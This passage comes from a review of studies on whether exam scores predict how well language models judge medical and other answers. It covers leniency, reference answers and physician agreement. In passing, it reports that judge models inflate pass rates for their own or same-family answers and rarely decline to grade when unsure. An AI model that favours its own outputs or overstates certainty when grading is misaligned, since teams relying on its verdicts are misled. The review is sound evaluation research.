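Newer models also score much lower without answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 questions from three English-language medical benchmarks, with and without options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the free-text answers against the answer key. A licensed veterinarian agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts they reviewed, so an overly strict judge probably did not cause the fall, although the veterinarian saw each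 verdict before rating it.

The real effect is probably smaller than 31 points, because the researchers removed the options from every question, including some that make little sense without them. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and many true statements could complete it. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* found a smaller gap on 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 88% with options and 68% without them in the first round, and 94% and 82% in the second. The gap may therefore shrink as models improve.

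Without answer options, the models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test lost between about 24 and 40 points, and the two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost the most. These uneven losses changed the ranking, which matters to someone choosing a judge. With options, MedGemma 27B scored slightly higher than Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Without them, it scored about 49%, against roughly 54% and 57% for the other two. A team choosing among these three by exam score would therefore have picked the one that recalled the least unaided.

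Answer options can also hide a large difference between two strong models. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that on one private set of dermatology cases, GPT-5-mini scored 100% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.9% with options. Without options, they scored 84.8% and 60.6%, and the gap grew from 5 points to 24.

The answer options in an exam question can reveal part of the diagnosis. In one KorMedMCQA-V question, a 67-year-old man has had a sudden, splitting headache for six hours, with a stiff neck and vomiting, and the candidate must diagnose him from a brain scan. All five options are bleeds inside the skull, so the candidate can locate the bleed without first having to suspect one. A judge grading an interview with the same man would have to think of a bleed without that hint to notice that the chatbot had failed to ask about it.

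Multiple-choice options also spare the candidate from deciding whether any answer is good enough. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes a test of this that replaces the correct option with "None of the above". The models tested, all old by now, became substantially less accurate, as they would if they had been choosing the least wrong option instead of recognising the right one. Choosing the least wrong option may be enough for a judge that ranks several consultations, but not for one that has to pass or fail a single reply.

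### Attention, strictness and restraint

Exam questions are short and include the facts that the candidate needs. Those in KorMedMCQA-V average 50 words. A judge of a patient interview has to keep track of many turns and notice what is missing, such as a question about allergies before the chatbot recommends an antibiotic. Exam questions hardly test these abilities.

A judge's strictness is also separate from its medical knowledge. Suppose two judges with the same knowledge both estimate that a reply is 80% likely to be safe. If one passes anything above 50% and the other requires 95%, they give opposite grades. They would still get the same exam score, because an exam only requires them to choose the most likely answer, not to decide how likely it must be. Clinicians set the passing threshold according to how a mistake would affect the patient. A model may set its threshold quite differently,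 which could explain why Gemini 3 Flash was lenient with numerical scores in *Medmarks*.

A good judge should also sometimes leave the decision to a physician, and exam scoring discourages that. KorMedMCQA deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so a blind guess among five options earns 0.2 marks on average, while a blank earns none. Judge models seem to abstain rarely. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested nine in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, and seven almost never abstained.

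Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models independently, made the same objection to ordinary knowledge tests when it introduced AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test that penalises wrong answers. For the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm also reports how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that in November 2026 only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher for factual knowledge on this test than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But at maximum effort, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

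The firm's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 and Carbon are almost equal in general ability, with 59 and 60 points on the firm's overall index at their top settings, but Opus 5.5 guessed more than four times as often. How often a model guesses can also change while its knowledge stays much the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had cut the rate from 92% to 51% with only a modest gain in accuracy. These tests measure how models answer questions, and a model that makes up facts might still be a careful judge. But the results make it hard to assume that the most capable model is also the best at holding back when it doesn't know the answer.

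A good rubric might make much of the judge's medical knowledge unnecessary. If one criterion is "recommends the measles vaccine within 72 hours of exposure", the judge only has to check whether the chatbot said so. Some experiments test this by grading the same answers with and without a reference answer. But no rubric covers every possible mistake. A chatbot could meet the vaccine criterion while also recommending a dangerous dose of vitamin A, and the judge would need medical knowledge to catch that.

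### Why the relation weakens among the best models

To calculate the effect of range restriction, suppose that exam scores correlate 0.7 with agreement with physicians across all models, weak and strong. This is generous, since KorMedMCQA correlates only a little more strongly with other exams and benchmarks. Exam scores would then account for 0.49 (0.7 squared) of the variation in agreement, and everything else, such as leniency and attention, would account for the other 0.51.

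Now compare only the top scorers. Their exam scores differ much less, so the part of the variation linked to the exam shrinks, while the rest stays as large as before. If u is the spread of scores (their standard deviation) among the top models divided by the spread among all models, the linked part falls from r² to r²u². The new correlation r' is the square root of that part's share of the new total:

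r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r at 0.7 and u at 0.25, the top of the fraction is 0.175. The bottom is the square root of 0.51 + 0.031, or about 0.735, so the correlation falls from 0.7 to about 0.24. If both measures follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the better judge about 75% of the time when the correlation is 0.7 and about 58% of the time when it is 0.24, compared with 50% by chance.

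The leading models' scores on the Korean exams are even closer together. On KorMedMCQA-V, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash both scored 96.9%, GPT-5 scored 93.9% and GPT-5-mini 90.1%, while the average of all 51 models was 55.9%. The standard deviation is about 3 points among these four and about 20 among the 33 models in Choi and colleagues' main results, so u is about 0.16. A correlation of 0.7 would then fall to about 0.16, and the higher scorer would be the better judge about 55% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four, and their scores have even less room to differ at the top of the scale.

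The three-point gap between GPT-5 and the two Gemini models is too large to be luck on 1,534 questions, unlike the two-question difference on the text-only exam of 2023. But the gap comes from questions about X-rays, heart tracings and other images, so this benchmark still separates the leading models partly by testing a skill that a judge of written conversations doesn't need.

The formula assumes that an extra point on the exam goes with the same improvement in grading at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If medical knowledge beyond a certain level doesn't improve grading, the correlation among the top scorers will be even lower than the formula gives. It could instead be higher if strong models vary less than weak ones in everything else that affects grading.

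Exam scores are more informative for a hospital that is choosing among small models because it has to run its judge on its own computers to protect patients' data. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the larger models from six developers scored within 5.9 points of one another on MedQA. Among the small models, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, scored only 67.5%. A gap that wide makes it reasonable to test Qwen first.

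### Saturated and public exams

Many exam questions no longer help rank models. The twelve models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested all correctly answered the same 47% of the 3,076 questions in the full multiple-choice test, and all missed another 3.5%. The four best models scored between 93.95% and 94.66% on MedQA, and their margins of error overlapped on all four benchmarks.

Some of the exam's official answers may also be faulty. The four leading models disagreed on 445 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the official answer to 60 of them to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. The scoring may therefore have given credit to the wrong model on more than one in eight of the questions that separate the best models. Removing the doubtful questions did not change the order of the twelve models, so the faulty answers are a reason to distrust small gaps in score but not the whole ranking.

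A model may also have seen the exam questions in training, because they are public. Kweon and colleagues planned to add new questions every year to limit this. Remembering the measles question would help a model with grading if it had learned the 72-hour rule from it, but not if it remembered only which option was correct.

To estimate how familiar models are with such questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed them only the answer options and asked them to write the missing question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each result matched the original. The two best models succeeded on about 26% of the questions, and the weakest on 9%. A 26% success rate is high for questions that often describe one particular patient, but it doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can sometimes work out the question from distinctive options.

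Memorisation can't explain most of the exam scores, however. The models averaged 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. If the whole difference came from having seen the questions, memorisation would add about 1.9 points to the score of a model that could reconstruct 26% of them. Easy questions are probably easier to reconstruct, so the true figure is likely lower. But less than a point separates the four leaders on MedQA, so a small difference in which questions they had seen could change their order. The test covered only English-language benchmarks, so the effect on KorMedMCQA could be larger or smaller.

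### What the experiments should show

If medical knowledge is what makes a good judge, agreement with physicians should rise with exam scores, even among strong models. A judge should grade worse on questions that it answers wrongly itself. Medical versions of a model should grade better than the general model they were built from, at least where the training improved their medical knowledge. Weaker judges should mainly miss clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, and should spot a repeated question about as well as stronger judges do.

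If the case against exam scores is right, the link between exam scores and grading ability should be clear when the comparison includes weak models and mostly disappear among the leading ones. Giving a judge a reference answer should remove much of its disadvantage on questions it can't answer itself. Models with nearly equal exam scores should differ widely in leniency. Exam scores should also predict how well a model grades single answers better than how well it grades whole conversations, where staying attentive and noticing omissions matter more.

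Very weak models should grade badly under both accounts, so a correlation that depends on including GPT-3.5 or a tiny open model isn't evidence for one account over the other.

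## Experiments that test answering and judging on the same questions

Researchers can test whether judges grade worse on questions they get wrong themselves by having a model answer a set of questions and then grade other models' answers to the same questions. The main experiments of this kind use exam questions, school maths and finance, not clinical dialogue. Their results look contradictory at first, largely because comparing models is different from comparing the questions that a single model can and can't answer.

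### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that models that answer questions better also judge answers better. They showed each judge 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked which was better. To make the pairs hard, they had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The 154 "knowledge" pairs came from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the rest tested reasoning, maths and coding. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted.

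Four models, all now superseded, also answered the questions themselves. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly, then the percentage of pairs that it judged correctly.

| Model | All questions | Knowledge | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 / 64.3 | 61.0 / 62.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 / 56.9 | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 |
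| GPT-4o | 54.6 / 56.6 | 48.7 / 50.7 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 / 47.1 | 33.1 / 49.4 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 |

Across all questions, the four models rank in the same order for answering and judging, and Tan and colleagues call the two abilities "highly correlated". The correlation between the overall scores is 0.99, but with only four models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1. The two abilities are also less closely related within a subject. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved similar shares of the coding problems, but Llama judged 50% of the coding pairs correctly and Gemini only 26%.

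Another test suggests that judges are less accurate on questions they are unsure about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of pairs correctly when GPT-4o had written the right and wrong answers, but only 44.8% when Claude had written them itself. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), but that difference is much smaller than Claude's drop.

Training can also improve judging a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B judged 40.9% of the pairs correctly, while a version trained specifically to score answers reached 62.3%, almost as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of that gain may come from the scoring method, because the trained version scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its verdict. Extra thinking time also helped OpenAI's o3-mini, which rose from 70.6% at its lowest setting to 80.9% at its highest, although it gained only 4.5 points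 on the knowledge pairs.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, found a much weaker link. Their judges graded 2,999 worked solutions, about half of them wrong, to school maths problems. For each solution, a judge had to decide whether it was correct and, if not, find the first wrong step and explain the mistake. DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet were close to GPT-4 at solving such problems. But on a combined grading score out of 100, they got 29.8 and 23.5, while GPT-4 Turbo got 50.5.

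Having to find and explain the error doesn't fully account for these gaps. On the right-or-wrong decision alone, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with the human annotators' verdicts, while Claude 3 Sonnet's had only 0.30. Range restriction is a likelier explanation, since models that all solve school maths well can still differ in the other skills grading requires.

Judging also depends on strictness, which Zeng and colleagues changed without changing the model. Claude 3 Sonnet at first passed only 35% of the correct solutions and failed 90% of the wrong ones. After the team added three example gradings to the prompt, two of correct solutions and one of a wrong one, it passed 88% of the correct solutions but failed only 45% of the wrong ones. Its knowledge of maths and its exam score were the same in both tests.

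Models trained specially for maths did worst. MetaMath-70B scored 0.0 and WizardMath 7B scored 0.2, because they kept trying to solve the problem or couldn't follow the grading instructions. A medical team would notice a failure that complete within minutes. Less extreme failures are more worrying for a team considering a specialised medical model, because they are harder to notice. DeepSeek-Math 7B understood the task but scored only 11.6, about half as much as Phi-3, a general model roughly half its size.

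### Eleven judges and 21 tasks

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile these findings. They tested eleven judge models, ranging in size from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, on 21 tasks. Fourteen tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, three were sets of school maths problems, and four used chatbot replies that people had compared. Each judge answered 100 questions per task, then judged whether three other models' answers to those questions were correct, for a total of 300 gradings per task. The grading prompt instructed the judge to work out the answer itself before giving its verdict.

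One of the fourteen MMLU-Pro subjects is health, so 100 of the 2,100 questions are at least similar to those on a medical exam. Lin and colleagues report results only for the fourteen subjects combined, even in their appendix. Health questions make up 7% of that combined set, so judges could behave quite differently on them without much effect on the published figures.

Although the four tasks with chatbot replies sound closer to clinical dialogue, they don't compare answering with judging in the usual sense, because the model grades replies in both roles. To "answer", it picks the better of two replies and is counted correct if people made the same choice. To "judge", it checks another model's pick. Lin and colleagues also restricted the study to single-turn exchanges, so none of the tasks tests whether a judge recalls what a patient said ten turns earlier.

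Among the eleven models Lin and colleagues compared, those that answered better generally also judged better. The trend was clear for MMLU-Pro, school maths and a set of writing tasks, and weaker for the other three tasks with chatbot replies. They plot this relation but don't give a coefficient for it. This comparison matters most to someone choosing a judge by its exam score, and it gives some support for doing so, at least for questions with one right answer and candidates that differ widely in ability.

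### Why judges look worse on questions they can't answer

Lin and colleagues then split each judge's gradings according to whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. They measured grading with the F1-score, which combines two shares: how many of the answers that the judge passed were really correct (precision), and how many of the correct answers it passed (recall). A perfect judge scores 1. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro:

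| Judge | F1 on questions it answered correctly | F1 on questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.86 | 0.55 |

All eleven judges show a large gap, which looks like strong evidence that a judge needs to know the answer. But Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the table, oddly does best on the questions it got wrong.

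Much of the gap could come from the questions themselves. A question that Llama 3.1 405B gets wrong is probably hard, so most of the answers it has to grade will be wrong too. When few answers are correct, the F1-score drops even if the judge grades in exactly the same way. A judge that passes every answer without reading it has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of answers that are correct, which gives

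F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This judge scores 0.89 if 80% of the answers are correct and 0.33 if 20% are. Those shares are invented, but they show that a judge with no knowledge could produce the same two scores as Llama 3.1 405B. The share of correct answers may also explain why Gemma 3 4B does so well in the last column, because a small model gets many fairly easy questions wrong and other models answer a good number of those correctly.

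The judges were also lenient. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers that each of the eleven judges passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The excess was 1 to 7 points on the main set of school maths problems and 23 to 36 points on the writing tasks. A lenient judge does worse when more of the answers are wrong, which widens the gap between its performance on easy and hard questions.

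Judges showed this leniency even when they knew the answer. When grading a wrong answer to an MMLU-Pro question they had answered correctly themselves, they scored only 0.46 to 0.75, depending on the model. Leniency also had little to do with model size. Llama 3.1 405B's pass rate was 20 points too high and Gemma 3 4B's was 17 points too high, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had the smallest excess, at 11 points.

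### The link question by question

To find out whether a judge's knowledge helps with grading, Lin and colleagues had to remove the effect of easy and hard questions. For each graded answer, they recorded three yes-or-no facts: whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself (G), whether it graded the answer correctly (J), and whether the answer was in fact correct (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which is the correlation that remains once A is held fixed:

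r(G,J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

Here r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and r_GA and r_JA are their correlations with A. The product r_GA × r_JA is the correlation G and J would have if they were related only through A.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and fails 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it knows the answer. It answers 75% of the questions correctly. On those questions, 80% of the answers it has to grade are correct, and on the others only 30% are. The judge will grade 86% of answers correctly on the questions it knows and about 64% on the rest, because it is better at grading correct answers and sees more of them on the questions it knows. The correlation between knowing the answer and grading correctly, r_GJ, is 0.25. Whether the graded answer is correct has a correlation of 0.46 with knowing the answer and 0.53 with grading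 correctly. The product of these two is also 0.25, so the partial correlation between knowing and grading, controlling for whether the graded answer is correct, is zero.

Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation for each judge on each of the three datasets in their main results, 33 in total. Twenty-five were below 0.3, and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations ranged from 0.13 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.29 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an average of 0.23. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is "largely independent" of its ability to answer.

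That conclusion seems too strong, because a small correlation between yes-or-no facts can correspond to a large practical difference. In the example above, a partial correlation of 0.23 would mean that the judge's grading is about 20 percentage points more accurate when it answers the question correctly itself. On those questions, it might catch 61% of wrong answers and pass 97% of correct ones, compared with 41% and 77% on the others. That difference would matter to a hospital. The average on MMLU-Pro is also very unlikely to be due to chance, since each judge graded 4,200 answers there.

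The school maths results, which supply 11 of the 33 correlations, are much less informative. The better models answered almost every problem correctly, so there were hardly any problems left to test how they grade answers to questions they got wrong. Lin and colleagues left this dataset out of part of their analysis for that reason.

The weak link within each model and the clear trend across models can both be real, because the first compares one model's judgments on different questions, while the second compares different models. A good medical student may grade essays better than a weak one, even if the good student makes almost as many grading mistakes on familiar topics as on unfamiliar ones. Whether a judge gets a single answer right depends partly on luck and on how convincing the answer sounds. These influences largely average out over hundreds of answers, which makes consistent differences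 between models easier to see. Stronger models also tend to be better at following instructions and checking arguments, which improves their grading even on questions where knowledge makes no difference.

The partial correlations are therefore weaker evidence against choosing judges by exam score than they seem. Lin and colleagues rightly warn that picking the top scorer on a benchmark "does not guarantee reliable evaluations", but the leniency they found supports this warning better than the weak correlations do, because researchers choose between models, not between questions.

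### Using the judge's own answer as a reference

Lin and colleagues also tried to make judges use more of their knowledge. They had the judge answer the question first, then gave it that answer as the reference answer for grading. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the question, so the main change is that the judge now has a written answer to compare with.

This raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average. Of the 33, 22 were now above 0.5 and one was below 0.3. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. Judges also became much better at catching wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, scoring 0.78 to 0.97 instead of 0.46 to 0.75.

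However, the judge's grading became worse on questions that it had got wrong, because it now compared other models' answers with its own faulty reference. A judge that had answered that the 13-month-old with the measles-infected brother needed only observation would fail a chatbot for correctly recommending the vaccine.

Whether the method helps therefore depends on how often the judge itself answers correctly. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which graded 80% of answers correctly by the ordinary method, now passes an answer only if it matches the judge's own. It grades every answer correctly on the 75% of questions that it answers correctly itself. On the others, it fails every correct answer and passes wrong answers that repeat its own mistake. If half of the wrong answers do so, it grades 84% of all answers correctly. But under the same assumptions, a judge that answers only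 40% of the questions correctly would grade 61% of answers correctly with the new method and 73% with the ordinary one. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU-Pro, where the method helped only judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. They expect that threshold to vary between datasets.

Exam scores predict grading better under this method almost by construction, since the judge in effect answers the exam questions again and marks other answers against its own. Lin and colleagues recommend choosing judges that work this way by their answering accuracy, which seems sensible for marking a diagnosis but would be risky for patient interviews. A judge that would have asked next about fever might fail a chatbot for asking about recent head injuries, although both are good questions. Lin and colleagues tested the method only on right-or-wrong verdicts and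 say that its use for comparing or ranking several answers remains uncertain.

### Reference answers written by experts

A correct reference answer should help a judge most on the questions it can't answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 finance questions and full answers written by professionals. The experts also graded 1,200 responses from various models, some to these questions and some to hard questions from a general chatbot benchmark. Without a correct reference, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly. Giving them the expert-written answers largely fixed the poor agreement on the other questions.

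These questions are closer to clinical advice than multiple-choice exam questions are. The data published with *No Free Labels* include requests to explain how two accounting standards treat impaired debt and to calculate a homebuyer's mortgage payments. Some responses answer a follow-up question. The experts could mark a response correct, incorrect or "not sure", and they sometimes chose "not sure".

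Krumdick and colleagues' first result may partly have the same cause as the large gaps in F1 that Lin and colleagues found. Questions that a judge can't answer are likely to be hard for other models too, and a lenient judge will do badly wherever most responses are wrong. The second result is harder to explain this way, because giving the judges expert-written answers removed most of the weakness even though the questions and responses stayed the same. This suggests that the judges lacked information. But a reference answer might also make a judge stricter, so added knowledge may not account for all of the improvement.

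If a reference answer supplies knowledge that a judge lacks, the judge's own ability should matter less. *Judge's Verdict* supports this. It compared 54 judges with human graders on 1,994 answers about general and technical topics, and gave both the correct answers. Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, had the highest correlation with the human grades, at 0.880. GPT-5-chat, a much newer and more capable model, came 33rd with 0.809. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that got only about half of the Korean licensing questions right, reached 0.800. A team that chose between the last two by exam score would have gained only 0.009 in correlation with human grades on this task.

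A judge may not follow the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. Judges were supposed to grade by the reference they received, but they often went by their own knowledge when the two conflicted. The test is artificial, and a judge that ignores a wrong reference may even help its user, given how many official exam answers look doubtful. In medicine, though, the reference can easily be right and the judge wrong. If a guideline has changed since the judge was trained, the judge may grade by the old advice and mark down a chatbot that follows the new guideline.

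A judge with an official answer to grade against can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge grading GPT-4o's responses to legal questions against official answers agreed with people on 88.3% of them. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all responses and wrongly passed 0.9%, which means it rejected 15% of the responses that people accepted and passed about 3% of those they rejected. Many of its errors may have involved answers that were accurate but less detailed than the official one. Lin and colleagues found that a judge without references was too lenient instead, though the judge and the task were different. For a medical chatbot, needless strictness is usually safer than leniency, but it could still penalise short, clear replies that suit patients.

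### Written work in legal exams

Law is a useful comparison for clinical dialogue because its exams often combine multiple-choice questions with long written answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the small Polish model Bielik-11B on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The first part has 50 questions with three options each, and the second requires a written judgment on a case. Each part is worth 100 points.

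The models achieved satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice part, which tested recall of the law, but none passed the written part, where they had to apply it. Karp and colleagues also had models grade the written judgments, but these grades often differed from those of the official examiners, so they were not a reliable measure of how poorly the models had done.

The Polish exam can't show whether models with higher exam scores are better judges. Only three models took it, and the written part had only one case, so the examiners graded very few judgments. It is still a warning that a respectable-looking multiple-choice score doesn't establish that a model can assess professional writing, even in the same area of law.

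*PLawBench* (2026) tested three newer models as judges of legal writing. It compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max with three legal experts on at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts most, so the team chose it as the judge. All three are strong general models, so the team had good reason to test them instead of relying on reputation.

*BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, shows a fault that such a comparison can miss if it includes only weak or very mixed work. Its judge graded 30 solutions written by people and 15 by models, and on some criteria it gave all 15 model solutions the same score. A judge like that might separate good human work from bad and still be useless for deciding which of two chatbots is better.

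None of these 2026 studies repeats the question-by-question comparison with the newest models. Doing so with medical exam questions would be fairly cheap. A team could have current models answer KorMedMCQA in free text and grade one another's answers, then use the official key to settle nearly all disputes without any physicians. Extending the comparison to patient interviews would be much more expensive, because physicians would have to decide which of the chatbot's questions were good.

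## Judge models compared with physicians on written medical answers

Philipp and colleagues built a German benchmark called MedQADE, in which five models answered medical questions and graded answers. Physicians graded the same answers, so the benchmark allows a direct comparison between how much a model knows and how well it grades, though for only five models. Other studies compare judge models with physicians on longer answers, and a few include judge models with extra medical training.

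### Nine judges and ten physicians

MedQADE has 3,800 questions from Ankizin, a German collection of medical study material. Each question is a sentence with one gap to fill with a word or short term. The five models produced 19,000 answers. Ten physicians graded all the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians graded each answer to the remaining questions, and the tenth physician settled their disagreements.

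The nine judge models followed the same written rules as the physicians. For a question about which vitamin is important for blood clotting, "vitamin K" and its chemical name, phylloquinone, both pass, but "fat-soluble vitamins" fails because it is too general. Grading even a one-word answer can therefore require some medical vocabulary.

Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612. Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, which gave a kappa of 0.709. The second figure is the fairer comparison for the judge models, because their grades were also compared with a majority view, which is less erratic than any one physician's.

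| Judge | Kappa with physicians | Share of grades that agree | Own answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.709 | 88.3% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% | 56.6% |
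| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% | 17.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash came very close to the physicians, although its 95% confidence interval (0.62 to 0.75) means it could be somewhat worse. It was also one of the two top scorers on the Korean exam questions with images, at 96.9%, so in this case a high exam score and good grading went together. Having several judges vote added almost nothing. The best combination of five models reached 0.695, and Philipp and colleagues chose it using the same 200 questions on which they measured it. *AI Consilium* describes another comparison in which pooling judges also improved agreement only a little, and the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

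### The five models that did both jobs

Philipp and colleagues don't report a correlation between answering accuracy and grading, so the two correlations here are new calculations from their published figures. Across the five models, the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa is 0.9, and Pearson's r is about 0.89. Both are high but uncertain, because they are based on only five models. The 95% confidence interval for Pearson's r runs from about 0.03 to 0.99, and two random rankings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time.

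Most of the correlation comes from the two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, which answered fewer than one question in five correctly and were also the worst judges. Accuracy is much less useful for choosing among the other three. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 23 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 3 27B, but its kappa was only 0.04 higher. GPT-5 Nano was 13 points more accurate than Gemma 3 27B but had a slightly lower kappa. The confidence intervals of all three overlap heavily.

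Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in grading. Qwen3-4B was only 1.4 points more accurate than Gemma 3 4B, but its kappa was 0.12 higher, three times the difference in kappa between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

The order of the top three also depends on the statistic. Ranking the judges by the share of grades on which they agree with physicians puts all five in the same order as their accuracy, with GPT-5 Nano one point ahead of Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 Nano may also have been at a disadvantage as a judge, because the team let it reason a little when it answered questions but not when it graded. They did the opposite with Gemini 2.5 Flash, allowing a little reasoning only when it graded. A cleaner test would have used the same settings for both tasks.

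The accuracy figures differ from usual exam scores because the models had no options to choose from and the team deliberately chose hard questions. For 80% of these questions, none of the five models had reproduced the official answer word for word. A multiple-choice exam would probably have given all five models higher scores and might have ranked them differently, as happened with MedGemma 27B when researchers removed the options from exam questions.

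Unlike exam candidates, the judges also had the official answer in their prompt. They were instructed to treat it as orientation and not to grade by it, but a judge that didn't know vitamin K's role in clotting could still read it there. This should have made the judges' own knowledge less important, yet the two weakest models graded badly. They may have lacked the vocabulary to recognise a synonym, or been poor at applying the rules. Either weakness would also lower a model's exam score, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the answers makes a model a good judge.

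### Grading their own answers and declining to grade

Five models both wrote answers and judged them, including their own. Philipp and colleagues compared the pass rate each model gave its own answers with the average pass rate those answers received from judges in other model families. Four of the five models gave their own answers a higher pass rate, by 7.91 to 16.29 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B gave its own a rate 4.42 points lower. The same comparison was made for judges grading answers from other models in the same family. In five of six cases, the judge's pass rate was higher than the average from other families, by 4.00 to 11.54 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash a pass rate 6.17 points lower.

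A bias of that size could easily change a ranking. Physicians put Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.4 points ahead of GPT-5 Nano, a gap within the range of extra points that judges gave their own answers.

However, some of the excess may not be self-preference. A judge that is lenient with all answers will also pass more of its own than other judges do, and the comparison doesn't subtract that leniency. A model can also make a factual error in an answer and then pass the answer because it makes the same error as a judge, rather than because it favors its own style. The harm to a team comparing chatbots is the same whatever the cause, and the obvious remedy is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. The same bias is harder to measure in the grading of conversations, since a conversation has no single right answer.

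Physicians and models were instructed to decline to grade an answer when they lacked the expertise. The median rate at which physicians declined rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two best judges, never declined. Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the core answers, and those grades looked as definite as the rest.

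The two weakest judges declined most often, Gemma 3 4B in 6.4% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 4.2%. But Qwen3-4B declined slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Only GPT-5 Nano showed a pattern like the physicians', and it declined only 1.4% of the time on the hardest questions. A hospital that planned to send a judge's doubtful cases to a physician would have had almost none to send if it had used one of the best judges.

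### Does medical training make a better judge?

Few researchers use judge models with further training on medical text. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies, and only six used a medically specialised judge.

The fairest test compares a medical model with the general model it came from. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B and a medical version of it, OpenBioLLM-70B, to grade 1,080 answers to short questions from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also tested Med42-8B, a small medical model. The judges had to rely on their own knowledge because they saw no reference answers. Three annotators with clinical or public health training also graded each answer, and the median of their grades was the standard. The table gives some of the results,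 and its last column shows the share of answers that received the most favourable grade.

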